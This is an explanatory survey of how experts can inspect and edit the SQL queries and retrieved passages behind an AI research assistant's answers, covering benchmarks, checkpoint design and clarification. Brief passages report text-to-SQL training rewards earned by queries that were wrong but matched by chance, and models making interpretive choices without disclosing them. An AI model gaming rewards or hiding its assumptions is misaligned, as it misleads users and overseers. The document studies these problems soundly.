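# Letting Experts Inspect and Edit the SQL and Retrieved Evidence Behind an AI Research Assistant's Answer

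## How an answer is assembled from a database and documents, and where it goes wrong

An AI research assistant answers questions for people who work with large collections of material, such as clinical trials, company accounts or historical diaries. Part of that material is usually in a database, as tables of figures, dates and categories, and the rest is prose. Some assistants use both. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns the user's question into a database query, and a search engine looks for relevant passages in the documents. The model then writes an answer from the results of both searches, a step called synthesis.

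A mistake can enter at any step, but the user normally sees only the final answer. Some interfaces therefore pause before synthesis and let a domain expert, such as a physician or historian who may not know any database language, read and change the query, its results and the passages. Such an interface might increase trust, meaning how far users believe the answers, or trustworthiness, meaning how often the answers deserve to be believed. Evidence that users trust the answers more is not evidence that the answers are right more often.

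### From question to answer

In *Talking to Data*, Sergeev, Goloviznina and colleagues (2025) describe a working assistant of this type that they built at the European University at St Petersburg for historians and anthropologists. Its material is 60,240 diary entries that 272 people wrote between 1900 and 1916, taken from Prozhito, a digital archive of mostly Russian diaries. Every entry has a date, and every author has a biography of a line or two. A historian who wants to know what doctors wrote about typhus in 1915 can use the biographies and dates to find doctors' entries from that year, but only the text of the entries shows what they said about the disease.

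The dates live in a relational database, which is a set of tables that link to each other through shared columns. SQL is the standard language for querying such a database. A query for the diary entries of August 1914 might look like this:

```
SELECT text FROM entries
WHERE date BETWEEN '1914-08-01' AND '1914-08-31'
```

To write a query like that, the model needs the schema, a description of the tables, their columns and how they link. The Petersburg system includes the schema in the model's instructions and limits the model to SELECT queries, which can read data but not alter it. Turning an ordinary question into a query is called text-to-SQL. If the question also concerns the authors, the query has to join two tables by matching rows that have the same value in a shared column, here the author's identifier. A join can repeat rows, which can mislead both beginners and models. For example,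 a diarist who wrote forty entries has one row in the table of authors but appears forty times after the join.

For the prose there is retrieval, the search for relevant passages. The system runs two kinds of search. Full-text search matches words, and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Semantic search compares meanings: an encoder model converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a question about doctors can find an entry that mentions only a surgeon. Each search gives a passage a score between 0 and 1. Ranking then puts the passages in order by a weighted sum,

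S = α·S_sem + (1 − α)·S_ft

where S_sem is the semantic score, S_ft the full-text score, and α the weight of the first. Diarists use no fixed terminology, so the developers set α to 0.9. For medicine or law, where exact terms matter, they suggest giving the full-text score more weight. Short database fields get similar treatment. A historian who asks for biologists should also find an author whose biography has "zoologist", which an exact SQL match would miss, so the system can score such fields by meaning and mix that score into the ranking with a second weight.

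The highest-ranking passages, called the evidence set, go into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the Prozhito assistant, the SQL mainly filters the diary entries, while in other assistants the query returns a count or total that goes straight into the answer.

Sergeev and colleagues tested the search on 50 questions, each with exactly five relevant entries in a test set of 125, and had it fetch five entries per question. With full-text search alone, 26% of the fetched entries were relevant. The best combination of the two searches reached 57%. Because the number of entries fetched equals the number of relevant entries, even the best combination missed 43% of the relevant entries.

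A separate test covered the writing step, with relevant passages supplied. Five language models, current in early 2025, each received a question and five relevant passages, and two annotators graded the answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores ranged from 4.00 to 4.54. Even with the right passages, the models sometimes fabricated facts, drew conclusions that the passages did not support, or mistook a person mentioned in a diary for its author. Newer models would presumably do better with the same passages, but they would still have trouble when the search missed a relevant one. The tests did not cover the SQL step.

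### A wrong answer that looks right

Suppose a physician asks such an assistant, "How many people took part in European trials of drug A, and was liver injury reported?" The drug and data are invented. One table in the database lists four trials, and a second lists the sites where each trial ran.

| Trial | People | Status | European sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100 | Completed | 2 |
| T2 | 200 | Completed | 3 |
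| T3 | 50 | Completed | 1 |
| T4 | 150 (target) | Still recruiting | 2 |

T4 has not finished recruiting, so its figure of 150 is the number of people the organisers hope to enrol. The document search returns six passages and keeps the top four. The sixth passage, which is dropped, comes from T3's report and records two cases of liver injury.

The assistant answers: "1,150 people, no liver injury." The right answer is 350 people and two cases.

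Nothing in that sentence reveals either error. A total of 1,150 is an ordinary size for a drug's trial programme, and "no liver injury" reads like a finding, although it means only that four passages did not mention any. The query was valid SQL and ran without an error message, and the search found passages about the right drug. Links to the sources, which the Prozhito assistant supplies so that researchers can check its answers, would be of limited help here, because they would lead the physician to four genuine passages that do not mention liver injury. The mistakes are visible only in the query, which counted some people several times and others before they had enrolled, and in a passage that fell below the search cutoff.

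A silent error is a wrong result that looks plausible and comes with no error message, and current models produce them readily. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,800 questions from text-to-SQL benchmarks and introduced a flaw into each, such as removing a necessary condition or asking for something the database did not contain. One example is a request for the "person with id 5" in a database with no general category for people. A model may assume, without saying so, that "person" means "actor" and write a query that runs without an error.

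When told only to write SQL, the 16 models tested detected the flaw in 32% of cases on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, detected it in 49%. Telling the models that the question was flawed raised detection to at least 85% for every model, but it also caused false alarms on sound questions. With that instruction, the largest Qwen3.5 model wrote SQL for fewer than 1% of the original, unflawed questions.

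### Why a query differs from an explanation

If the physician asked the assistant how it got 1,150, the answer might well be that it added up the participants in the completed European trials, an explanation that is plausible but false.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) explain the problem with relying on such accounts in *Iterated Decomposition*. They worked at Ought, the research organisation that developed Elicit, a scientific literature review assistant. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but nobody can verify from the text that the answer depended on that reasoning. But if one call to the model writes the reasoning and a second call receives that text, with no other information from which it could solve the task directly, the written reasoning must have been part of what caused the answer.

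An SQL query meets this condition. The database computes the result only from the query and the stored data, not from the user's question or the model's commentary. If an expert changes the query, anyone can reproduce the resulting change in the number. The evidence set meets the condition less fully. It contains every passage from the collection that the model was given, so an expert who reads it knows what the search contributed. But the model also draws on its training, and it can misread or ignore a passage, as the models in the Prozhito test did. It can also misreport a correct query result. An expert who has checked the query result and the passages therefore still needs to check the answer against them.

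Ought was interested in intermediate steps for more than explanation. Language models are usually trained by rewarding their final outputs. Reppert and colleagues worried that on complicated tasks, people would end up rewarding answers that looked good but were worse in ways the graders could not measure. Their alternative was process supervision, which means building the work out of steps that people can understand and checking those steps as well as the outcome. They also expected that without good tools for process supervision, training on outcomes would perform better.

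ICE is a tool that records the trace of a program that makes many calls to a language model. Its developers built it and tried it on questions about scientific papers. They could open any call in the trace and read the exact input, the output, and the code that produced it. They ran the program on papers for which they already had correct answers, found where each failure began, rewrote that step and ran the program again.

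Most of the failures that Elicit's developers traced began in the search. At the time, Elicit answered each question from the single paragraph that ranked highest for it. When asked whether a clinical trial had used a placebo, the system got 14 trials wrong, and in all 14 it had failed to select the part of the paper that stated most clearly that a placebo was used. When asked how well participants had kept to their treatment, it wrongly answered in 51 cases that the paper did not mention adherence, and in all 51 the selected paragraph did not mention it. This is the same mistake as the missing liver injury. When the developers supplied the right paragraphs by hand, accuracy on the adherence task rose from 53% to 77% with no change to the step that wrote the answers.

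Repairing the steps raised accuracy at describing the placebo from 25% to 65% on papers held back for testing, though there were only 20 of them. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% at reporting adherence to treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing papers. On the simpler question of whether there was a placebo, accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but a search for keywords like "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, so some of the system's complexity was unnecessary.

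These results come from 2022 models, and the people reading the traces were developers who already had the correct answers. Each repair they made also improved the program for every later question. The physician asking about drug A has only one question and no correct answer to compare against. Ought's figures are good evidence that a trace can lead people to the step that failed, but they don't measure how often an expert would find the fault without already knowing that the answer was wrong.

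Since then, researchers have brought process supervision into the training of text-to-SQL models. Training normally rewards a query if it returns the same result as a reference query, but an incorrect query can also do this. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) used a program to check whether the rewarded queries would also match the reference queries on other data. On average, 33% would not. One of them averaged the prices of individual items where the reference averaged whole orders, and it earned its reward because the customer in the test data only ever bought one item at a time.

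Zhu and Choi therefore reduced the reward for such queries. They also penalised the model for not checking its query in writing against each definition supplied with the question. Before they added this penalty, 8 of 33 failures on a validation set came from ignoring a definition. For example, one model counted recipes with less than 5 units of sodium as sodium-free, when the definition required zero. With the penalty, 1 of 23 failures had this cause.

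### How accurate text-to-SQL is in 2026

Two benchmarks dominate the field. BIRD, described in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases, and its questions come with notes on specialist knowledge. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can run past 100 lines. The usual score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query.

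By these measures, progress has been very fast. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) lists the top scores as of 24 September 2026. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the version for the Snowflake database system, the best score had risen from 23.8% at release to 96.7%. On BIRD it was 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for a group of data engineers and database students. General-purpose models scored lower on BIRD in mid-2026. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 80.04% for Google's specialised system.

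The benchmark with the far longer queries has the higher score, which is a little odd, and there is reason to doubt both scores. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit the benchmarks with the help of an AI reviewer. They found errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of 498 distinct questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items whose reference queries were public. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten, so a model that correctly excluded kindergarten would be marked wrong.

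To see how much this matters, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and ran 16 open-source systems on the old and new versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction correlated only weakly (0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement), although the uncorrected sample had ranked the systems much as BIRD's full development set of 1,534 questions does (0.85). For anyone choosing a system, this is worse than a uniform bias, because the order of the leaderboard is also unreliable.

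The 52.8% error rate includes items whose question is ambiguous or whose background note is wrong, so it is not the share of reference queries that are wrong. In the fully corrected version of Mini-Dev that Zhu and Choi used, experts had changed 26.5% of the queries. The Spider error rate describes an answer key that the benchmark's maintainers updated in October 2025, and it is unclear how many of those errors remain in the key used for the 96.7% score. To the extent that they remain, a system can score that high only by reproducing them.

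Zhu and Choi's own model scored 93.8% on the corrected BIRD questions. This is level with the human score, but the comparison is approximate because the human score comes from BIRD's original test questions. They attribute 69% of the remaining failures on BIRD to ambiguous questions, where the model chose a defensible reading that differed from the answer key's. Scores were much lower on Spider 2.0, where a related model they trained on the same corrected data got 37% on one part and 56% on the Snowflake version.

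Real databases are probably harder still. Argo-Bench simulates a food delivery company's records in 235 tables and has 210 tasks, many of which require forecasting or a decision after the data work. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks. This score measures much more than SQL, but Tomitsuka and colleagues report that models often analysed the wrong quantity, which is the kind of mistake that produced 1,150. The researchers also kept their tables free of the contradictions and leftovers that accumulate in a real company's database.

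In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train small text-to-SQL models for a real customer, a department of a large enterprise. Each model was allowed at most 10 invalid queries on 100 of the customer's production questions. Four of eight attempts exceeded that limit. One of those four scored 75.8% on the original Spider benchmark, above its 60% target, but produced SQL that would not compile for 13 of the 100 questions. Such failures produce an error message. They were the only failures the researchers counted on the production questions, so it is unknown how many of the remaining queries ran but returned the wrong rows.

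## Choosing what to show and where to pause

The physician who read "1,150 people, no liver injury" saw only the assistant's final answer. Before writing it, the assistant had interpreted the question, written a query, computed a table of results and ranked six passages. The interpretation, query, table and ranked passages are intermediate artefacts, and the system could have paused at any of them for the physician to approve or change it. A point where the system pauses for this is called a checkpoint.

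The designer of such an interface chooses which artefacts to show, how much detail to include, and how often the system pauses for the expert. It can pause at every step, once per phase of the work, or only when its confidence is low. The designer also decides whether the expert may skip these checkpoints.

### What the expert sees

Different artefacts expose different errors. A reader can't tell from the total of 1,150 that anything is wrong, but the rows behind it show T1 twice, T2 three times, and T4 marked "Still recruiting". A physician who reads no SQL could notice all of that. Other errors are visible in the query but not in the rows, such as a condition that wrongly excluded a trial. For the passages, the interface has to show some of what the search rejected as well as the top four, because the report of liver injury was sixth.

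Showing everything doesn't work either. An early version of the spreadsheet assistant in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) highlighted every cell it had changed. The eight users who tested it found this overwhelming and asked to see how the assistant had computed the values. The finished tool, PISTA, therefore shows the formula behind a change. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user reads one formula and an explanation.

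An SQL query is compact in the same way, since a single condition can include or exclude thousands of rows. But a physician can judge a list of trials more easily than a WHERE clause, so an interface for domain experts probably needs both, with one of them collapsed by default. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) has a similar design goal for research assistants, which is to give an overview of the whole process and show the details of each action on demand.

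### Step by step or phase by phase

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of spacing the checkpoints. The systems it tested wrote Python, not SQL, but the problem is much the same.

They first watched 15 people, all of whom regularly analysed data, use ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 106 steered the AI, including 36 that corrected one of its assumptions. Another 76 inspected the data and 57 checked results. The AI's replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and a typical conversation contained 20 replies. Participants lost track of the accumulated assumptions, and some asked for an undo button.

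The researchers then built two systems that show the AI's assumptions as editable text. Each assumption, such as what units a column uses, is paired with the action the AI intends to take. The stepwise system divides a task into small subgoals, such as cleaning a column or filtering rows. It shows the assumptions for one subgoal, waits for approval, then writes and runs the code before moving to the next. The phasewise system covers the whole task at once in three phases. It first presents assumptions about every relevant column and the output, then a plan, then the code. A third system, the baseline, works like ordinary ChatGPT. It lists its assumptions but doesn't let users edit them, and it runs all the code immediately.

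Eighteen people fluent in Python each attempted two tasks on each of the three systems, for a total of 108 attempts. The researchers had adjusted the tasks and data until the AI failed every task in ten out of ten trial runs on every system. In one task, which asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to extract the numbers from the ratings column. Participants knew they were supposed to find such mistakes. If they said they had finished while an error remained, the experimenter gave them a hint.

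Participants felt more in control with both new systems than with the baseline, and found it easier to check the AI's work and intervene when it went wrong. Task success and completion time did not differ significantly.

The number of hints is a better guide to accuracy than the success figure, because hints helped participants finish 101 of the 108 attempts correctly. In 31 attempts, participants declared the task done with errors still in it. The researchers gave 13 hints with the baseline, 10 with the phasewise system and 8 with the stepwise one, over 36 attempts each. A real drop from 13 to 8 would be useful, but with 18 participants, a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.606). The experiment establishes that people felt more in control, but it neither establishes nor rules out an improvement in accuracy.

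The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date, but the participants' complaints are probably less dated. The phasewise system overwhelmed people with information. The stepwise one didn't, but several users disliked not knowing what was coming next. Some avoided correcting an early assumption because the system would then regenerate everything after it and discard their later edits. Many wanted to see a result before deciding what to correct.

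Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting the system attempt the whole task first and then offering many places to intervene. If a research assistant's queries can only read the database, running the query and the search before pausing has little downside, and the expert can then judge the query alongside the rows it returned.

### Checking while the agent works

PISTA allows more checking during the work. It pauses when it changes data or the logic of a calculation, or when it makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups smaller operations together. Under that rule, an assistant working on drug A would stop to confirm what counts as a European trial, but not to report that it had looked up a column name.

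Sabouri and colleagues tested PISTA with 16 people, mostly graduate students, and compared it with a baseline that did the whole task and then summarised its changes. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the baseline. An average of 2.12 problems were identified per session with PISTA, some of them by the tool, compared with 1.75 with the baseline. With PISTA, participants wrote much shorter prompts and could afterwards explain in more detail what the agent had done.

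They also trusted PISTA more. One participant said this trust made thorough checking feel less necessary, which is worrying because PISTA left almost half of the subtasks undone. As with the Python systems, the users' experience improved far more clearly than the results.

Pausing during the work can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats deciding where to put checkpoints as a scheduling problem. If ten steps are each right 90% of the time, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. If a user checks only at the end and finds a mistake, they must search the whole history for the first error, and the agent must redo everything from that point. Frequent checks reduce the searching and rework, but each check also takes time.

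The algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. In one example, five steps are right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and every check, inspection and repeat takes the same amount of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second, third and last steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The time saved rose to about 29% when the agent's error came early, but when the error came late, the extra checks took 4.5% more time than they saved.

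The schedule minimises time if every check gives the right verdict, but in the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

### When a checkpoint pays

A checkpoint can be worthless or harmful if people miss errors and sometimes "correct" things that were right. A small calculation, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, shows when this happens.

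Suppose that the SQL is right 90% of the time, retrieval 85% and synthesis 95%, and that errors at the three stages are independent. An answer is right only if every stage is right, so 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 72.7% of answers are right. Now suppose that experts review the first two stages and fix 60% of the SQL errors and 50% of the retrieval errors, but introduce errors into 2% of the correct items at each stage.

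| Stage | Right without review | Right with review |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 90% | 94.2% |
| Retrieval | 85% | 90.8% |
| Synthesis (no review) | 95% | 95% |
| Whole answer | 72.7% | 81.3% |

A designer who can include only one checkpoint should put it on retrieval. Reviewing only the passages raises the total to 77.6%, compared with 76.1% for reviewing only the SQL. Although reviewers are better at fixing SQL, retrieval has more errors to fix.

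In general, let p be a stage's accuracy without review, d the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and f the share of correct items that they spoil. After review, the accuracy is

p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term is the correct items that survive and the second is the errors that reviewers repair. Review helps only if p′ is greater than p, which means

(1 − p)d > pf

If the same SQL reviewers, with d = 0.6 and f = 0.02, check 1,000 queries from a better model that is right 98% of the time, they fix 12 of the 20 errors but spoil about 20 of the 980 correct queries. Accuracy falls from 98% to 97.2%. The break-even point for these reviewers, d/(d + f), is a model accuracy of 96.8%, and the checkpoint lowers accuracy for any model above it.

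The break-even point depends heavily on f, but few studies measure f. Every task in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment contained errors, so participants had no correct analysis to spoil. *EduPanel* (2026) provides a rough comparison from another field. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every catch led to a repair and every false objection spoiled a correct answer, review would improve the results only when the AI's accuracy was below 81%. Both rates probably overestimate how often experts would repair or spoil an answer, because experts often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings.

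The value of d can also change for the same reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. As models improve and errors become rarer, p rises and d may fall, and both changes weaken the case for the checkpoint.

A repair can also create a new fault. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined mid-case corrections to clinical AI systems. In a hospital cohort, structured corrections resolved 74% of first errors, compared with 26% for bare rejections. But a new potential harm followed 28% of the structured corrections and 19% of the rejections. In the formula, d should therefore count only repairs that leave the whole item correct.

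The weakest assumption is that errors in the SQL and the search are independent. If the assistant misunderstands the question, both may go wrong for the same reason, and an expert who corrects the query still has to correct the search. One early check on what the question means could then help more than two later ones.

### Pausing only when the system is unsure

A very accurate stage can still benefit from review if the system sends the expert only the doubtful cases. If the system flags 100 of the 1,000 queries in the earlier example, including 12 of the 20 errors, accuracy among the flagged queries is only 88%. The same reviewers would fix about 7 of those errors and spoil about 2 correct queries, raising overall accuracy from 98% to 98.5%. These numbers are also illustrative, and the gain depends on the system being able to identify doubtful queries.

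Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested how well a commercial system's confidence scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The system withholds low-scoring answers. On BIRD's 1,534 development questions, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the system withheld 36% of its correct answers.

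The researchers got better results with a simpler signal. They had the model answer each question five times and counted how many results agreed with the one it would show. On a second benchmark, Spider, a score built mainly on this agreement ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 73% of the time, up from 57% for the original score. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 49% to 9%. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so the exact figures are uncertain.

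Agreement between samples doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Venkat and Anjali give the example of an organisation that wants to know how many of its sites in a given state store a chemical. The obvious query searches the location column for the state's name and finds 2 sites. The correct count is 213, but nobody has filled in that column for years. Five samples could all return 2, just as they could all count the 150 people whom trial T4 has not yet enrolled. An expert is most useful on these errors, but a checkpoint that pauses only when samples disagree would skip them.

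The threshold for pausing should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer one point, a withheld answer nothing and a wrong answer a penalty of λ points. An answer is then worth delivering only if its probability of being correct is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ = 1 and 90% when λ = 9. With λ = 1, the paper's monitor raised the accuracy of delivered answers from 54% to 69%, but the share of questions answered fell from 84% to 55%. With higher penalties, it delivered almost nothing. The agents used older models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. If an expert is available, an interface could send the withheld answers for review instead of discarding them.

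Another approach lets the model decide when to ask for help. *HLR-SQL* (Eckmann, Urban and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that assembles a query from smaller ones, running each as it goes. The system is instructed to ask the user a question after an execution error or when it detects an ambiguity. The researchers tested it on Spider questions after splitting the database tables so that each query needed more joins.

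| Joins needed | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| 5 | 33.5% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 8.3% | 20.8% |

On BEAVER, a benchmark of real company databases, help raised accuracy from 10.8% to 18.2%. The model was GPT-4o mini, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would perform.

However, a second copy of GPT-4o mini played the user instead of a human, and it had access to the correct SQL. Real experts lack that access, and they also misread questions and get tired. The gains are best read as what a well-informed helper could add.

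Eckmann and colleagues also used a language model to sort a sample of 1,446 of the system's questions, and report that people without SQL knowledge could answer 78% of them. This is less encouraging for a physician than it sounds, because most of those questions concerned the structure of the database, such as which column stores a film's genre. Only 9% of the sample concerned the subject matter or its rules.

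Asking for help only after an error message or a detected ambiguity is a further weakness, because an assistant that does this would probably have answered the physician without pausing. The query that produced 1,150 ran without an error, and the models in Lin and colleagues' tests mostly missed flaws in a question unless warned of them.

### What the questions cost

Asking more often does not reliably help more. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users. They assigned each question an attention burden, which was higher if the question was hard to read or if the model could have found the answer itself. Limiting the models to between one and three questions cut this burden by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of the task score they had earned with unlimited questions. The tradeoff was worse in a research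 task where the user held back clues, with limits averaging between one and eight questions cutting the attention burden by 16% and the score by 9%.

A system can skip questions whose answers would not change the result. *AskWise* (2026) runs the candidate queries to check whether choosing between them affects the result, and asks only about the choices that do.

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of letting agents ask the user questions while they search the web and write long reports. Each of seven models completed 100 tasks twice, once alone and once allowed to ask up to five questions: one while planning, three during the research and one before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user, guided by a finished report that the agent couldn't see. The score measured how closely the agent's report matched that one.

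Interaction raised the average score by 6.39 points out of 100. It improved the report in 74.4% of cases and made it worse in 19.9%. Some of those losses may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model, which the researchers did not measure. Weaker models tended to gain more, which is consistent with the condition for a useful checkpoint. The number of questions did not reliably predict the gain. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 8.0 points from about one question per task, while Qwen3-235B gained 5.7 from about three. The computing cost per report rose from $0.99 to $2.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from $0.47 to $0.59 for GPT-5.1.

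When the researchers limited questions to one stage, both models they tested scored highest with planning, even though that stage allowed only one question and the research stage allowed three. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 53.5 to 62.3 with a question at the planning stage, but only to 55.2 with one just before writing. This is consistent with the argument for checking the meaning of the user's question first.

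Feng and colleagues also had two real users answer one model's questions on ten tasks. The score rose from 71.3 to 76.8, compared with 78.4 for the simulated user, so the simulation did not greatly overstate the benefit on these tasks. But the score measures whether a report covers what the user wanted, not whether its facts are right. A report could score well and still wrongly give 1,150 as the number of participants.

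### Compulsory or optional

Few of these studies tested whether experts should be able to skip a checkpoint. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which examined people's accounts of using the AI agent OpenClaw, suggests that users accept mandatory approval if it comes in the right place. They objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they could not answer. One user had a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human," and left the rest to the agent.

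For a research assistant, the natural place for such a rule is just before synthesis, when the query results and passages are ready but the model has not yet written its answer. At that point, the expert also needs to be able to do more than approve or reject. A physician who can only reject the total of 1,150 cannot tell the assistant that T4 is still recruiting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval mechanisms, describes some that let users attach comments or changes to their approval.

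## Settling what the question means before the query runs

T4's recruitment target got into the total because the assistant, without saying so, counted the enrolment figure of every trial in the table as people who "took part". If it had shown a line such as "Adds up enrolment for all trials, including those still recruiting", the physician would probably have excluded T4 immediately, and the total would have fallen from 1,150 to 850. Clarifying the question would not have removed the other 500 surplus people, because they come from the join, which repeated T1 and T2.

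The interpretation is worth checking first because a misunderstanding can cause errors in both the query and the document search. This check also requires the least knowledge of SQL and the most knowledge of the subject. A database engineer would probably spot the repeated rows sooner than a physician, but might not know that the enrollment figure for a recruiting trial is a target, or whether raised liver enzymes amount to liver injury.

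### How often clinicians' questions need clarifying

In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had 14 physicians query the records of 100 intensive-care patients. Most used health records almost daily but knew little SQL. Each physician tried two interfaces, both running GPT-5.4. The single-turn interface answered every question immediately, choosing one interpretation and explaining it. The conversational interface asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous and allowed follow-up questions. Two pilot studies added logs from seven more healthcare professionals.

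The conversational interface asked for clarification on 24.8% (40 of 161) of the questions these 21 people wrote themselves, but on only 1.8% (1 of 56) of those the researchers had prepared in full detail. Most benchmark questions resemble the prepared ones, so benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a system handles the questions clinicians ask.

Of the 42 clarification exchanges, 64.3% depended on clinical knowledge or knowledge of the record system. The most common issue was which patients to include. One user asked for patients "most recently admitted" with pneumonia, without saying how far back to look. Another asked about potassium chloride prescriptions, which could mean the doctor's order or the dose a patient received, and the database stores these in different tables. Thirty-six of the 42 exchanges took only one reply to settle.

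The 24.8% figure measures how often the system asked for clarification. It doesn't show how often clarification was needed, because some physicians complained that the system asked too often, and the figure leaves out every ambiguity the system overlooked.

The physicians preferred the conversational interface. It scored 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 68.2 for the single-turn interface. Ten of the 14 physicians trusted its results more, and the other four trusted both equally. Clarification may not fully explain the preference, because several physicians said they valued being able to check and correct results through follow-up questions.

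Lee and colleagues later reviewed 186 of the conversational interface's answers and judged 134 (72.0%) correct. They did not score the single-turn answers from the same sessions, so it is unknown whether the interface the physicians trusted more was also more accurate. About a quarter of the wrong answers carried over a mistake from earlier in the conversation, such as a badly defined group of patients.

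### Choices that models make without mentioning them

A system can only ask about an ambiguity it has detected. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested how often models disclose that a request has more than one reasonable reading. One of their examples is "average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the films' daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

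Each of the 204 tests consisted of three nearly identical requests. Two specified a different reading each, and the third left the choice open. The instructions told the models to state any important assumption and to supply SQL for other readings. Even so, among the tests where a model could compute both readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both for the open request only 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. When a model left out a reading, it could usually compute that reading if asked directly (72–94% of cases, depending on the model). Most of the omitted readings were therefore ones the model could compute but didn't disclose, so a model that writes better SQL would not necessarily fix the problem.

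These choices can greatly change an answer. A BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting the joined rows gives 2,260, which is the number in BIRD's answer key, while counting each account once gives 55. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, accepting either reading raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

A correct answer can also come from a lucky guess. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 database tasks with several details missing and let it question a simulated user. On one set of 171 tasks, asking questions raised accuracy from 22.8% to 74.3%. But the tasks contained 3.6 ambiguities on average, and the model asked about only 2.6 of them. In 40.4% of the tasks, it got the right answer without asking about every ambiguity. The same guess could be wrong for another user who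 means something else.

The model's accuracy rose from 64.9% when the researchers told it to ask two questions to 88.9% when they told it to ask ten. But when told to ask ten, it asked an average of 2.9 questions per task about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user could not answer.

Li and colleagues also had the model plan its questions in advance. It planned 4.1 questions per task but asked only 3.3, because it often became confident after a few answers and skipped the rest. Their fix, PlanPool, keeps the questions in a separate list and blocks the final query until the model has asked or deliberately dropped each one. The share of tasks in which the model raised every ambiguity and answered correctly rose from 33.9% to 49.1%. On a second set of 225 tasks, PlanPool raised more of the ambiguities, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. The model could solve all of these tasks once it had every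 clarification, so the results are limited evidence about harder SQL. An interface for experts could display such a list so that the physician sees which questions the model dropped.

### Confirming which columns the words refer to

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *QueryGenie*, built a system that asks the user to confirm its interpretation before it writes any SQL. The process has four steps:

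1. The user selects the relevant tables and types a question.
2. The model matches phrases in the question to database columns. It might match "SAT scores", for example, to separate columns for reading, maths and writing.
3. The interface underlines each matched phrase in yellow. Clicking on one shows the column names and some sample data. The user can choose a different column or reword the question, which starts a new round of matching.
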